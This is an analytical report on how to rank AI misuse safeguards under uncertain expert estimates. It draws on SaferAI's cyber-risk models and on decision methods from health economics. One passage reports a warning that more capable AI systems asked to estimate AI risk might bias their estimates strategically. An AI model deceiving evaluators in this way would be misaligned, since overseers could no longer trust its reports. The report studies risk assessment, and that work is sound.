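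### How SaferAI models cyber misuse

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, provided a good test of these objections in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method for estimating AI risk in numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's best unit. Each model multiplies four risk factors:

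expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

The probability of success is itself a product of the success probabilities of the attack's tactics, because in the models an attack succeeds only if every tactic does. The tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through the victim's network, come from a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK.

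For each kind of attack, the team first estimated a baseline, the damage attackers would do without useful help from AI. They drew on threat reports, police and government data and past cases, and one specialist reviewed each model. The data have gaps because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often conceal breaches.

The team next estimated how AI changes each factor. No data link an AI system's test scores to the damage criminals do with it, so the team asked experts to judge. The estimates used two sets of hacking tests, Cybench, which has 40 exercises from security competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. For each factor, the experts estimated its value if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

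Nine of the 43 specialists whom SaferAI approached agreed to take part. They covered one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company by a group of about ten professionals. The procedure had two rounds:

1. Working alone, each expert gave a best guess for every factor at every difficulty level, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. This came to about 50 sets of estimates per expert.
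2. The experts discussed their estimates and reasons in an online workshop, which people with strong forecasting records led.
3. Each expert then gave a second and final set of estimates, again alone.

This took too much time and money to repeat for the other eight models, so the team prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of five imagined security specialists. These simulated experts answered in a single round, because further rounds had not improved the estimates in early trials. One human specialist checked for implausible values. Jackson and colleagues warn that using an AI system to estimate the effect of AI is circular, and that more capable systems might bias their estimates strategically.

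Finally, the team combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. They fitted a probability distribution to each expert's figures for each factor. For each draw, they picked an expert at random and sampled every factor from that expert's distributions, so that one person's pessimistic estimates were sampled together. They also asked for the probability of each tactic given that the previous one had succeeded, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps.

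### How far the estimates differed

Murray and colleagues compare the baseline with two levels of AI capability, one matching the best test results known in October 2025 and the other able to solve every task in both sets of tests. In seven of the nine models, the 2025 level raised the expected damage. The higher level raised it further, and in almost every model it also widened the uncertainty about the total. AI systems have improved since, so the more uncertain results are probably now more relevant.

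The nine human experts agreed fairly well about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the tasks the AI could solve. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty in the total.

The experts' stated confidence was not a reliable guide either. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's ought to report a wide range. Murray and colleagues tested this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with how far the expert's best guesses were from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for the most consistent expert, 0.08 for the least consistent, and 0.38 on average. One estimate of a factor with AI was three times lower than the baseline without it, and one expert gave the same answer for all the tasks linked to a factor, however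 difficult. Murray and colleagues note that consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since all nine experts could be far from the truth.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied through the model, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

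The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than people did, perhaps because one language model produced them all. People's estimates of the chance of extreme damage rose as AI became more capable, and a few very bad outcomes raised their average estimate of total damage above the middle half of the distribution. The simulated estimates stayed closer to the median, and their uncertainty followed no clear trend.

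Narrow ranges can even reverse a result. In two of the models, those for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues explain that the simulated experts expected AI tools to create some friction for skilled attackers, and that they often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one.

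The second reason is the way the averages are calculated. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline damage per attack has a most likely value of 10 and a range from 1 to 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If a simulated expert's estimate with AI has a higher most likely value of 12 but a range of only 5 to 25, the mean is 13. The model's average damage per attack then falls by 45%, even though the most likely value rose.

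### What the differences would do to a ranking

The nine risk models cannot yet rank safeguards because they don't include any. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't respond. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the result by the probability that an attacker gains unrestricted access. They left this factor out because determined attackers could already get past most protections. Adding it would not be enough to compare an output filter with weight security. Someone who steals the AI system's weights can run it without the filter, so the risk model would have to represent misuse and theft as separate routes.

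Applying differences of the same size to the four safeguards shows how those differences could affect a ranking. All figures below use a λ of 10.

| Change to the invented example | Expected net benefit of weight security | Expected net benefit of the filter | Highest expected net benefit | Filter's probability of being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 20 | Weight security | 80% |
| Weight security averts 70% fewer deaths in severe draws | 6 | 20 | Output filter | 80% |
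| No draw is severe | −5 | 20 | Output filter | 100% |
| Every safeguard averts a tenth as many deaths | −5.6 | −7 | No added safeguard | 0% |

In the second row, the recommendation changes but the filter's probability of being best does not. The third row represents experts who are too sure of the usual outcome. It leaves out the draws that give weight security its value, so one safeguard appears certain to be best and there appears to be no reason to pay for research. A ranking based on overconfident estimates therefore looks stronger than one based on estimates that reflect the real uncertainty.

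The probability of being best also doesn't show whether experts disagree. When the computer picks each of nine experts equally often, this probability is the average of their nine personal probabilities. A result of 78% could mean that seven experts are certain that one safeguard is best and two are certain that it isn't, or that all nine are 78% sure. In the first case it might help to find out what the two dissenters know, while in the second nobody knows the answer.

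With so few people, the result depends heavily on who accepts the invitation. Seven of the nine experts favoured the first safeguard, or 78%, and one more dissenter would have lowered that to 70%. Even if the nine were a random sample of all qualified experts, which volunteers are not, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all experts who favour the first safeguard would run from about 40% to 97%.

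Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful about rankings than these calculations suggest. They argue that two models could give very different figures for annual damage and still rank three interventions in the same order, and that such agreement is a good sign. They also think a model too weak to show whether a risk is below a safe limit may be good enough for choosing priorities.

Two safeguards can be ranked without a precise risk estimate if they act on the same kind of attack and each cuts one factor by a known proportion. Suppose one cuts the probability of success by 30% and the other cuts the number of attackers by 20%. Because the four factors multiply, the first averts one and a half times as much damage as the second, whatever the values of the factors. Experts could disagree tenfold about the number of attackers without affecting that order.

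The argument is weaker for safeguards against different kinds of attack, because errors in one model may not match those in another. It also fails for net benefit, as the last row of the table shows. Reducing every effect to a tenth does not change the order by deaths averted or by cost per death averted. But the costs stay the same, so at the same λ the best choice changes from weight security to doing nothing. The same safeguard can therefore avert the most deaths in two models, while the best one to buy, or whether to buy any, differs between them.

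### Published comparisons of safeguards

None of the 2026 AI risk work on safeguards appears to report a probability of being best or of any other rank, and most of it doesn't include the distributions needed to calculate one. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026), for example, models controls on employees' use of personal AI tools at work, using a single run and fixed values chosen by the authors. The paper describes its results as directional, not empirical.

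*Belief at Risk* (2026) proposes a measure of the risk from AI agents and lowers it according to how effective the controls are. In its example, requiring human approval cuts unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, an effectiveness of 80%. The formula uses the 80% figure without an interval. If the incidents were independent, chance alone would give a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 88%, so the data could not show that this control was better than another with an estimated effectiveness of 75%.

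The largest recent survey doesn't compare individual safeguards either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 areas of risk over the next five years. They put the probability of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, at 10% or more in 18 areas if current trends continue. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimates remained above 10% in five areas and above 5% in all 24. These answers suggest the experts expect safeguards to help, but the question covered the mitigations as a package.

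The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes closest to the position that nobody should publish a ranking. It lists its example risk mitigation methods alphabetically and warns that not all of them will suit every developer.

### The reply to sceptics

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI accept much of the criticism. They do not recommend using their exact numbers for decisions at present, and they describe the results as illustrations, not forecasts. They do think the models can support "relative and directional analysis such as risk prioritization", which might include ranking safeguards. But even the direction of a result needs checking before anyone relies on it, because in two of the nine models a fall in damage came partly from the way the simulated experts stated their ranges.

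They publish numbers mainly so that other experts can find the exact points on which they disagree. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues gives the example of a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyberattacks, which is hard to refute. If a model instead predicts a tenfold increase and the recorded damage barely changes, the modellers know that something is wrong. Murray and colleagues add that nuclear power and aviation also began with rough estimates and improved them over decades.

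The workshop on ransomware supports this reply. Some experts argued that AI would make little difference to the number of attackers, because the main barrier is being accepted by an established criminal group. One such group had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could use old ransomware code that is already public. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI system that is excellent at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom. Someone could investigate each of these specific questions, which would have been lost in a general warning about AI and cybercrime.

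The reply is a good reason to publish the inputs but a weaker one for publishing a ranking, because a ranking combines disagreements that the inputs show separately. A reader who sees only that the filter has an 80% probability of being best cannot tell whether the experts disagree about attackers, ransoms or the chance of a theft.

Refusing to publish a ranking has a drawback too, because a developer with a limited budget still has to choose among safeguards, like the payer in Claxton's argument. If the analyst gives no ranking, the developer will use someone's informal ranking, which rests on guesses about the same quantities. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), for example, used another report's list of expert priorities to choose which safeguards for AI agents to look for in companies.

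The objection that risk estimates are guesswork applies at least as strongly to informal rankings as to calculated ones. An informal ranking may be right, and it avoids the false precision of a percentage, but critics cannot see the assumptions about attackers or damage behind it, so they cannot find the ones that are wrong. Decision makers need a report that states its guesses and shows which ones affect the ranking.

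### Threshold analysis

When risk estimates are weak, one option is to report them more coarsely. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues describes a scheme that sorts likelihood and severity into bands that each span an order of magnitude. This avoids overstating precision but often doesn't help in choosing among safeguards. Weight security, the filter and account checks avert 4.4, 3 and 1.8 expected deaths, so all three would probably fall in the same band.

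Threshold analysis, a method from health economics, keeps the numbers but asks a different question. It reports how far an input would have to move before the recommendation changed. (This threshold is a value of an input, and is separate from λ.) The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate each option's expected net benefit from the best available estimates, and note which is highest.
2. Change one input and hold the others fixed until another option has the same expected net benefit.
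3. Report that value and the option that takes over, or report that no possible value changes the choice.
4. Repeat for the other inputs, and compare each result with the range of values that informed people consider plausible.

In the invented example, weight security has the highest expected net benefit, 34, and the filter comes second with 20.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the choice changes | New choice |
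|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the situation is severe | 20% | Below 12.8% | Output filter |
| Deaths weight security averts in a severe draw | 20 | Below 13 | Output filter |
| Deaths weight security averts in an ordinary draw | 0.5 | None | – |
| Cost of weight security | 10 | Above 24 | Output filter |
| Deaths the filter averts in a severe draw | 3 | Above 10 | Output filter |
| Cost of the filter | 10 | None | – |
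| λ | 10 | Below 2.31 | Account checks |

The choice doesn't depend on how many deaths weight security averts in ordinary draws or on how much the filter costs. Weight security would still have an expected net benefit of 30 if it averted no deaths in those draws, and the filter would reach only 30 if it were free. A developer therefore need not spend money estimating either input more accurately. The cost of weight security could also more than double without changing the choice.

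The two inputs about severe draws have much less room to fall before the recommendation changes, only a little over a third each. SaferAI's human and simulated experts differed by 70% about some quantities. If experts differed that much about the deaths averted in a severe draw, the lower estimate would be 6, well below the limit of 13, and the report should say that the recommendation depends on whose estimate is right. If every expert gave at least 15, the report could recommend weight security without first settling who was right.

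The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require a probability distribution for every input. An expert who thinks the chance of a severe situation is 15%, not 20%, can see that the disagreement doesn't affect the choice, while one who thinks it is 5% can see that it does. Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar check for models that lack outcome data. If large changes in an input barely affect the result, errors in that input matter less. They add that this insensitivity makes a model less vulnerable to bad estimates but doesn't show that the model represents the real risk.

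*Governing Bring Your Own AI* includes a partial test of this kind. Changing one general parameter and the weights in its governance score did not reverse its reported trends. But the test did not vary the figures for how much each family of controls reduces risk, which a ranking of controls would depend on most. The paper leaves this to future work.

Changing one input at a time can make a recommendation look more robust than it is. Neither a 15% probability of a severe situation nor a figure of 16 deaths averted by weight security in a severe draw changes the choice alone. Together they reduce the expected net benefit of weight security to 18.25, and the filter becomes the better choice. An analyst should also change related inputs together. For example, dividing every safeguard's effect by about 4.3 changes the choice from weight security to account checks. That is a smaller change than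 the tenfold gap SaferAI sometimes found between human and simulated estimates of AI's effect on total damage.

Threshold analysis also doesn't show how likely an input is to cross its limit. Someone has to judge whether a 12.8% chance of a severe situation is plausible, and that judgement may come from the same few experts. But they have to judge only the inputs with narrow margins, and only whether the true value is above or below a stated number.

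The method can also estimate roughly how large an error in the model's structure would have to be to change the choice. Weight security and the filter cost the same, and weight security averts 1.4 more expected deaths a year. Adding an omitted route to harm would therefore reverse the choice if the filter would avert more than 1.4 expected deaths a year from that route and weight security would avert none. The calculation does not show whether such a route exists. But a security team can probably discuss whether a missing route of that size is plausible more usefully than whether the filter's probability of being best is really 80%.

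## How the list of options and shared inputs change the probabilities

An option's probability of being best can change with the list of options it is compared against, even if the developer fully accepts the draws. At a λ of 10, the filter beats account checks and no added safeguard in all ten draws, so its probability of being best is 100% if the analyst leaves weight security off the list. Including weight security lowers that probability to 80%, although the filter's costs and effects are the same in both cases.

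An option's expected net benefit and its probability of beating another given option don't depend on what else is on the list. For example, adding options doesn't change the filter's expected net benefit of 20 or the 80% of draws in which it beats weight security. Adding an option that is best in some draws does raise the expected loss of every existing option, but by the same amount, so the order of those options doesn't change.

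### Similar options divide the draws between them

Suppose five suppliers sell filters almost identical to the one in the example. Each costs 10 and averts about 3 deaths, and their net benefits differ by a few thousand dollars, which vary randomly between draws. Each filter is then best in about a fifth of the ordinary draws, or 16% of all draws. Weight security is still best in the severe draws, so its probability of being best stays at 20%, which is now the highest of any option. A developer that chose the option most likely to be best would therefore switch from the filter to weight security if the number of suppliers rose from one to five.

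In this example, the switch leads to the option with the highest expected net benefit only by coincidence. If weight security averted only 4 deaths in a severe draw, it would still be best in 20% of draws and each filter in 16%. The developer would then buy weight security, with an expected net benefit of 2, instead of a filter with an expected net benefit of 20.

Summaries of rank have the same fault. With one filter on the list, doing nothing has a SUCRA of 0.27 and weight security 0.20. With five filters, weight security stays at 0.20 but doing nothing falls to 0.11, so adding filters unrelated to either option reverses their order. Expected loss does not have this fault. It stays at about 20 for weight security and 34 for each filter, to within a few thousand dollars.

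Near-copies are common because many safeguards have a setting that the developer can adjust continuously. A filter can block more or fewer answers, and a developer can check any share of its accounts. O'Mahony and van Rosmalen (2011), in *How Cost-Effectiveness Acceptability Curves Vary with the Number of Treatment Strategies Compared*, studied the equivalent problem for a hypothetical treatment that doctors can give at any dose. They added more and more doses to the comparison and found that the effect on the acceptability curves depends on how the uncertainty about the doses is correlated:

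- With no correlation, each dose does well or badly independently of the others. The curves fall towards zero as the number of doses grows, because each new dose takes some of the draws.
- With perfect correlation, the same dose wins in every draw. Its curve is at 100% over the range of λ where that dose has the highest net benefit and at 0% everywhere else. Adding doses narrows the range until only a spike remains.
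- In an intermediate case, doses that are close together have more strongly correlated results. The curves may start at 0% or 100%, as they do with perfect correlation, but they eventually fall towards zero.

A calculation shows where the spike comes from. Suppose there is no uncertainty, and a dose of size d costs d² and averts d deaths. A dose of 5 is best at any λ from 9 to 11 if the analyst compares only whole-number doses, but only from 9.9 to 10.1 if the analyst compares doses in steps of a tenth. O'Mahony and van Rosmalen conclude that the curves are partly arbitrary unless the number of options and the steps between them have an objective basis.

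Pelham Barton (2011), in *What happens to value of information measures*, tested whether the expected value of perfect information is also sensitive to the list of options, using a stylised model of once-in-a-lifetime screening for a hypothetical cancer. The model first allowed screening only at ages that are multiples of 16 years, then 8, then 4, and so on. At every λ where screening at some age was better than no screening, the acceptability frontier fell to zero, while the expected value of perfect information levelled off above zero. Splitting a range of ages more finely changes which age wins in a draw, but neighbouring ages have almost the same net benefit, so the loss from choosing the wrong one is small. Barton concludes that a model with a slightly limited set of options gives a reasonable approximation. A developer could therefore model a filter at a few levels of strictness and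 still get roughly the right value for further research.

Analysts who want to keep the probabilities can group similar options, because the probability that some filter is best remains 80% however many suppliers there are. They can also relax the curve, as Wolff and colleagues did, so that near-ties count as best. If every option with a net benefit within $100,000 of the highest counts as best, each of the five filters has a probability of 80% and weight security has 20%. These probabilities add up to more than 100%, so the report must explain what they mean. Wolff and colleagues compared margins based on ranks, fixed amounts and percentages, and percentages worked best. Relaxing the curve helped less with the breast cancer model than with another data set, possibly because the results of the model's screening policies were highly correlated.

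### How a dominated option can be the most likely to be best

Weight security dominates the filter, but the filter has the highest probability of being best. With two options, this requires a skewed distribution, but with three or more it can happen even when every distribution is symmetric. Barton, Briggs and Fenwick (2008) showed this in *Optimal Cost-Effectiveness Decisions*. They used normal distributions to rebuild an earlier comparison of several treatments, and varied the spread of the results and the correlations between them.

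They found that an option can be the most likely to be cost-effective at some values of λ even if it is subject to extended dominance, meaning that a mixture of two other options would achieve more for the same money. They also found that the option with the highest expected net benefit may never be the most likely to be best. Epstein attributes these results to correlation between the options combined with differences in how much their net benefits vary. In Epstein's varicose vein model, a dominated treatment comes first in a third of draws.

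In an invented example, three options cost the same. Option A has a net benefit of 10 in every draw. Options B and C each have a normally distributed net benefit with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 10, so A dominates both on average.

| How B and C vary | A is best | B or C is best | Expected value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| In opposite directions | 8% | 92%, split equally | 7.0 |
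| Exactly together | 54% | 46%, always tied | 3.5 |

The expected net benefits of A, B and C are 10, 9 and 9 whether B and C vary together or in opposite directions. When they vary in opposite directions, one of them nearly always has a high net benefit, so A is best only if both are close to their average. B and C are then each best in 46% of draws, nearly six times as often as A. When they vary together, their net benefits are low in the same draws, and A is best more than half the time.

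A chart of costs and effects would not show this difference. Barton and colleagues found that changing the correlations between options left the cost-effectiveness plane unchanged, because the plane shows each option's results without showing which came from the same draw. They recommend reporting the acceptability frontier with the expected value of perfect information.

The expected value of perfect information doubles in the table when B and C vary in opposite directions, so expected loss is also sensitive to correlation. Naveršnik (2015), in *Output correlations in probabilistic models with multiple alternatives*, found that correlations between the costs of eight screening options, and between their health effects, strongly affected the probability of being cost-effective and had an even stronger effect on the expected value of perfect information. Naveršnik regards this as a reason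 to use both measures, because a method that didn't respond to correlation would misstate the uncertainty. This is right, but the analyst must then estimate the correlations correctly.

### Sampling shared inputs once per draw

Correlation between safeguards often comes from inputs they share. The number of attackers, for instance, affects the value of both a filter and account checks. An analyst who samples such an input separately for each option gets the wrong probabilities, even if every distribution is correct.

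Two hypothetical safeguards cost the same, but one removes 30% of the harm and the other removes 31%. Without them, the harm is equally likely to be 1 or 100 expected deaths. Both safeguards would face the same harm, so the 31% safeguard is better in every draw. But if the analyst samples the harm separately for each safeguard, there are four equally likely combinations.

| Harm sampled for the 30% safeguard | Harm sampled for the 31% safeguard | Deaths averted by the 30% safeguard | Deaths averted by the 31% safeguard | Better safeguard |
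|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 31% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.30 | 31 | 31% |
| 100 | 1 | 30 | 0.31 | 30% |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 31 | 31% |

The 31% safeguard now appears best in only 75% of draws. In the third row, the 30% safeguard appears best because the analyst has assumed a higher baseline risk for it.

Expected loss has the same problem, and the error can be larger. At a λ of 10, the true expected loss of the 31% safeguard is zero, because it is never the wrong choice. Separate sampling gives it an expected loss of 74, because the loss is nearly 300 in a quarter of the draws. A developer might then spend tens of millions of dollars on research into which safeguard is better, when the answer is already certain. Separate sampling gets only the difference between the safeguards' expected losses right. The 31% safeguard averts about half a death more on average, worth 5, so its expected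 loss is 5 lower with either method of sampling.

This mistake is easy to make when different teams model different safeguards and someone later compares their results. Sampling each shared input once per draw and using that value for every option avoids it. SaferAI applies a similar principle to differences between experts by taking all the factors in a draw from the same expert. To compare safeguards, readers need to know which good results occur together, and they can see this if a report publishes the draws but not if it gives only the mean and interval for each safeguard.

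The effect of a correlation also depends on how close the decision is. The University of York's *PSA Correlation*, an online tool that reruns one model with different correlations between its inputs, shows that the effect on the probability of being cost-effective varies with the distance between the cost-effectiveness ratio and λ. If one option is far ahead, few draws are close enough to the dividing line for a correlation to move them across it.

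### Comparing packages of safeguards

A developer can use both the output filter and weight security. Suppose each removes its own share of the harm that the other leaves. In an ordinary draw, the filter removes three quarters of the 4 deaths and weight security removes an eighth of the remainder, so together they avert 3.125. In a severe draw, the filter removes a tenth of the 30 deaths and weight security removes two thirds of the remainder, so together they avert 21. The pair costs 21, with 10 for each safeguard and 1 for making them work together.

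At a λ of 10, the pair has a net benefit of 10.25 in an ordinary draw and 189 in a severe one. Its expected net benefit is 46, compared with 34 for weight security alone and 20 for the filter alone. But the pair is not the best option in any draw. In ordinary draws the filter alone is better by 9.75, because weight security is mostly wasted, and in severe draws weight security alone is better by 1. The pair's acceptability curve at this λ is therefore at 0%, and a developer that dropped every option with a low probability of being best would drop the one with the highest expected net benefit.

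Ranking by expected loss correctly puts the pair first, with a loss of 0.8 × 9.75 + 0.2 × 1 = $8 million, compared with $20 million for weight security. But this works only if someone has put the pair on the list. Without it, the expected value of perfect information is $20 million, so a developer might pay up to that much for a study that is worth at most $8 million once the pair is available.

Adding the pair also raises the probability that the option with the highest expected net benefit is not the best one, from 80% to 100%, yet the value of perfect information falls from 20 to 8. Barton and colleagues include the reverse case among their counterintuitive results, noting that the value of information can rise when the probability of a wrong decision falls. The value of perfect information is the probability of being wrong multiplied by the average loss when wrong. Choosing weight security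 is wrong in 80% of draws and loses 25 each time, while choosing the pair is always slightly wrong and loses 8 on average.

Three safeguards give eight possible packages, including doing nothing. The next table assumes that the safeguards combine in the same way as the pair and that each one after the first adds 1 to the cost.

| Package | Cost | Net benefit, ordinary draw | Net benefit, severe draw | Expected net benefit | Probability of being best | Expected loss |
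|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and weight security | 21 | 10.25 | 189 | 46 | 0% | 8.2 |
| All three | 26 | 9.2 | 189.4 | 45.2 | 0% | 9.0 |
| Weight security and account checks | 15 | 5.75 | 191 | 42.8 | 20% | 11.4 |
| Weight security | 10 | −5 | 190 | 34 | 0% | 20.2 |
| Filter and account checks | 15 | 19.5 | 31.2 | 21.8 | 0% | 32.4 |
| Filter | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 34.2 |
| Account checks | 4 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0% | 40.2 |
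| No added safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 54.2 |

Weight security with account checks is better by 1 in severe draws than weight security alone, so it has taken the latter's entire 20% probability of being best. The filter alone could lose its 80% just as easily. If the extra cost of combining safeguards were 0.4 instead of 1, the filter with account checks would have a net benefit of 20.1 in ordinary draws and would take all 80%. The expected loss of the filter alone would rise only from 34.2 to 34.4.

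The table also shows how deciding on each safeguard separately can go wrong. Each of the three is worth buying compared with doing nothing, so a developer that assessed them one at a time would buy all three. But the package of three is worth 45.2, slightly less than the pair. On their own, account checks cost $2.22 million per death averted, the lowest of any safeguard. Added to the other two, they cost 5 and avert only 0.42 more deaths, because the others have already removed most of the harm in ordinary draws. That is about $11.8 million per death averted, more than λ. The margin is thin, and account checks would be worth adding if combining safeguards had no extra cost.

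Dakin and Gray (2018), in *Decision Making for Healthcare Resource Allocation*, give a medical example of the same mistake. Statins and blood pressure drugs both cut the rate of heart attacks and strokes by a percentage, so each prevents fewer in a patient who already takes the other. Against no treatment, a statin costs £13,541 per quality-adjusted life year. The blood pressure drug, assessed separately, costs £16,119, so a payer with a limit of £20,000 would adopt both. But a direct comparison of the four possible combinations shows that adding the blood pressure drug to the statin costs £54,760 per quality-adjusted life year, and that the statin alone is the best choice.

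They define an interaction as any case where one treatment changes the extra cost or benefit of another, and they recommend treating combinations of interacting treatments as alternatives, of which the payer chooses one. This is always correct, even when the treatments turn out not to interact, but it takes more work. Ten safeguards form 1,024 packages, many nearly identical. Listing them all splits the probability of being best among so many packages that the acceptability curves become very low, but expected loss remains usable.

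Dakin and Gray offer ways to keep the list of options short. An interaction changes the choice only if it is larger than the gain from the added treatment and works in the opposite direction, so analysts can ignore interactions that are small compared with the differences between options. They can also settle some decisions first. If a safeguard is clearly worth having with or without the others, the analyst can assume it is in place when assessing the rest. A developer could also choose its best response to each kind of incident before deciding how much monitoring to buy, because monitoring does little good if nobody acts on what it finds.

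The assumption about how safeguards combine affects every measure, including expected loss. Adding the effects of the filter and weight security would raise the estimate of average deaths averted by the pair from 6.7 to 7.4, and its expected net benefit from 46 to 53. Two barriers that each stop 90% of attackers together let through 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if the same skilled attackers get past both. Dakin and Gray consider factorial trials, which test each treatment alone, both together and neither, the best evidence on interactions. A developer could run such a test on a filter and account checks by switching each on and off while testers try to misuse the system. Where no such evidence exists, Dakin and Gray advise using the most plausible assumption instead of assuming no interaction.

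### Fixing the list before the run

An analyst who can change the list after seeing the results can often change which option has the highest probability. Someone who prefers weight security can enter the filter at five levels of strictness, and someone who prefers the filter can enter it once. Neither has altered any figure about costs or effects, so a reviewer who checks only the inputs will find nothing wrong. Five steps, taken before anyone runs the model, make this harder:

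1. List every safeguard the developer could deploy in the period the decision covers, including those already in place.
2. Combine them into packages, and give a reason for leaving out any package, such as a budget limit or two safeguards that cannot run together.
3. Treat settings as one option if their net benefits are likely to differ by less than a stated amount.
4. Identify the inputs that several packages share, and sample each of these once per draw.
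5. Publish the list and the rules. If someone later proposes another package, report the results with and without it.

The first step matters because a safeguard's value depends on which safeguards the developer already has. Weight security adds 34 for a developer with no safeguards and 26 for one that already uses the filter.

Publishing the list of options also lets outsiders notice missing ones, which the expected loss does not reflect. If the analyst compared only the filter, account checks and no added safeguard, the filter would have a 100% probability of being best and an expected loss of zero. Both figures would make the decision look settled, although adding weight security to the filter would more than double the expected net benefit.

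## How readers interpret a probability of being best

The dispute over what to report turns partly on how people read the figures. Al's defence of the acceptability curve, that it describes uncertainty and recommends nothing, works only if readers take it that way. At a λ of 10, a report on the four safeguards would give the output filter an 80% probability of being best and weight security 20%. Readers could misinterpret these figures in three ways:

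- They could take the 80% for a large benefit, although it doesn't depend on how far ahead the filter is.
- They could assume that the option most likely to be best is the one to choose, although weight security is worth 14 more on average.
- They could take the 20% as evidence against weight security and drop it.

The most closely related experiments showed people charts of uncertain results and asked how often one option would beat another and what they themselves would do.

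### Precision mistaken for size

A large trial can measure an average very precisely even if individual results vary widely. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested whether readers confuse uncertainty about the average with variation in individual results. In their game, players slide a boulder across ice against an equally skilled rival for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". A player could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win 57% of the time. A risk-neutral player would therefore pay up to 17.5 Ice Dollars to rent it.

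The researchers recruited 2,400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and analysed the answers of the 1,743 who passed an attention check. Some people saw 95% confidence intervals for the average of 1,000 slides. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover the range of individual slides. Both charts used the same data.

| What people saw | Estimated chance of winning | Average amount offered |
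|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 86% | 80 |
| Prediction intervals | 67% | 50 |
| Correct answer | 57% | 17.5 |

A caption that described both kinds of interval narrowed the gap in offers from 30 to 18. A second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, added a boulder with four times the advantage, which raised the correct probability of winning by 19 percentage points, to 76%. People who saw prediction intervals raised their estimates by 10 points. Those who saw confidence intervals raised theirs by only 3, so they could barely tell a small effect from a large one.

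A probability of being best expresses the same kind of uncertainty as a confidence interval, so the experiment is relevant to the acceptability curve. After 1,000 slides with each boulder, the probability that the special one has the longer average slide is over 99.99%, although it adds only 4 metres. People who were shown this result as two narrow confidence intervals greatly overrated the boulder. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the first error, reading a high probability as a large benefit, but the evidence is indirect because no participant saw the percentage.

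*An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments on the same confusion and concludes that even experts are prone to it. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to regulators, because Hofman and colleagues chose questions that suit a person with one contest to win. They note that policy makers may care more about the average over a large group. For a regulator whose rule covers many AI systems, the average is often the right quantity, but there is still a danger that a precise estimate of a small average will look impressive.

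### From a probability to a choice

Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, asked people for both an estimate and a decision. The 622 people in their analysis, recruited from Mechanical Turk, managed an imaginary sports team. Each chart showed the points the team might score with and without a new player. People estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player, which is the probability of being best when there are only two options. They then decided whether to pay $1 million in play money for the player to improve their chance of a $3.17 million award.

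The team had a 50% chance of winning the award without the player. The fee was worth paying only if the player raised that chance to about 82%, which meant that the team with the player had to outscore the team without the player at least 74 times in 100. A player could therefore be more likely than not to improve the team and still not be worth the fee.

People underestimated the probability with every type of chart. The average error was 8.6 percentage points with dot plots, in which each of 20 dots stood for a 5% chance, and 14.8 points with plain intervals. Smooth density curves without a marked average led to the best decisions overall, although their average estimation error was 12.4 points, larger than that of dot plots.

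Decisions also depended on how spread out the scores were. With a narrow spread, the average person whose chart had no marked averages decided almost optimally. With a spread three times as wide, people paid too readily and were as likely as not to buy a player who raised the chance of the award to only about 72%. A team with that player would outscore the old team about 66 times in 100, which is well below 74 but also well above 50, so these people were not simply buying whatever was more likely to be better. But they knew the price and the prize, which someone reading a bare ranking of safeguards often would not.

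The spread may have mattered because many participants seem to have judged by distance alone. Of the 442 people who described their method in enough detail, 62% mentioned only the distance between the two sets of scores, and 8% judged that distance relative to the spread. For the same probability on the same axis, a wider spread puts the two averages further apart, so the player looks better to people who consider only distance.

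Judging by distance was a mistake in this game because the size of a win didn't matter, but it could be an advantage when comparing safeguards. A risk-neutral developer needs exactly the distance between two average net benefits, and a reader who compared 34 with 20 would choose weight security. A report that gives only the probabilities, 80% and 20%, leaves out that distance, which most of these readers looked for. This is an argument for showing expected net benefit or expected loss, though it assumes that people would read a chart of net benefits as they read a chart of scores.

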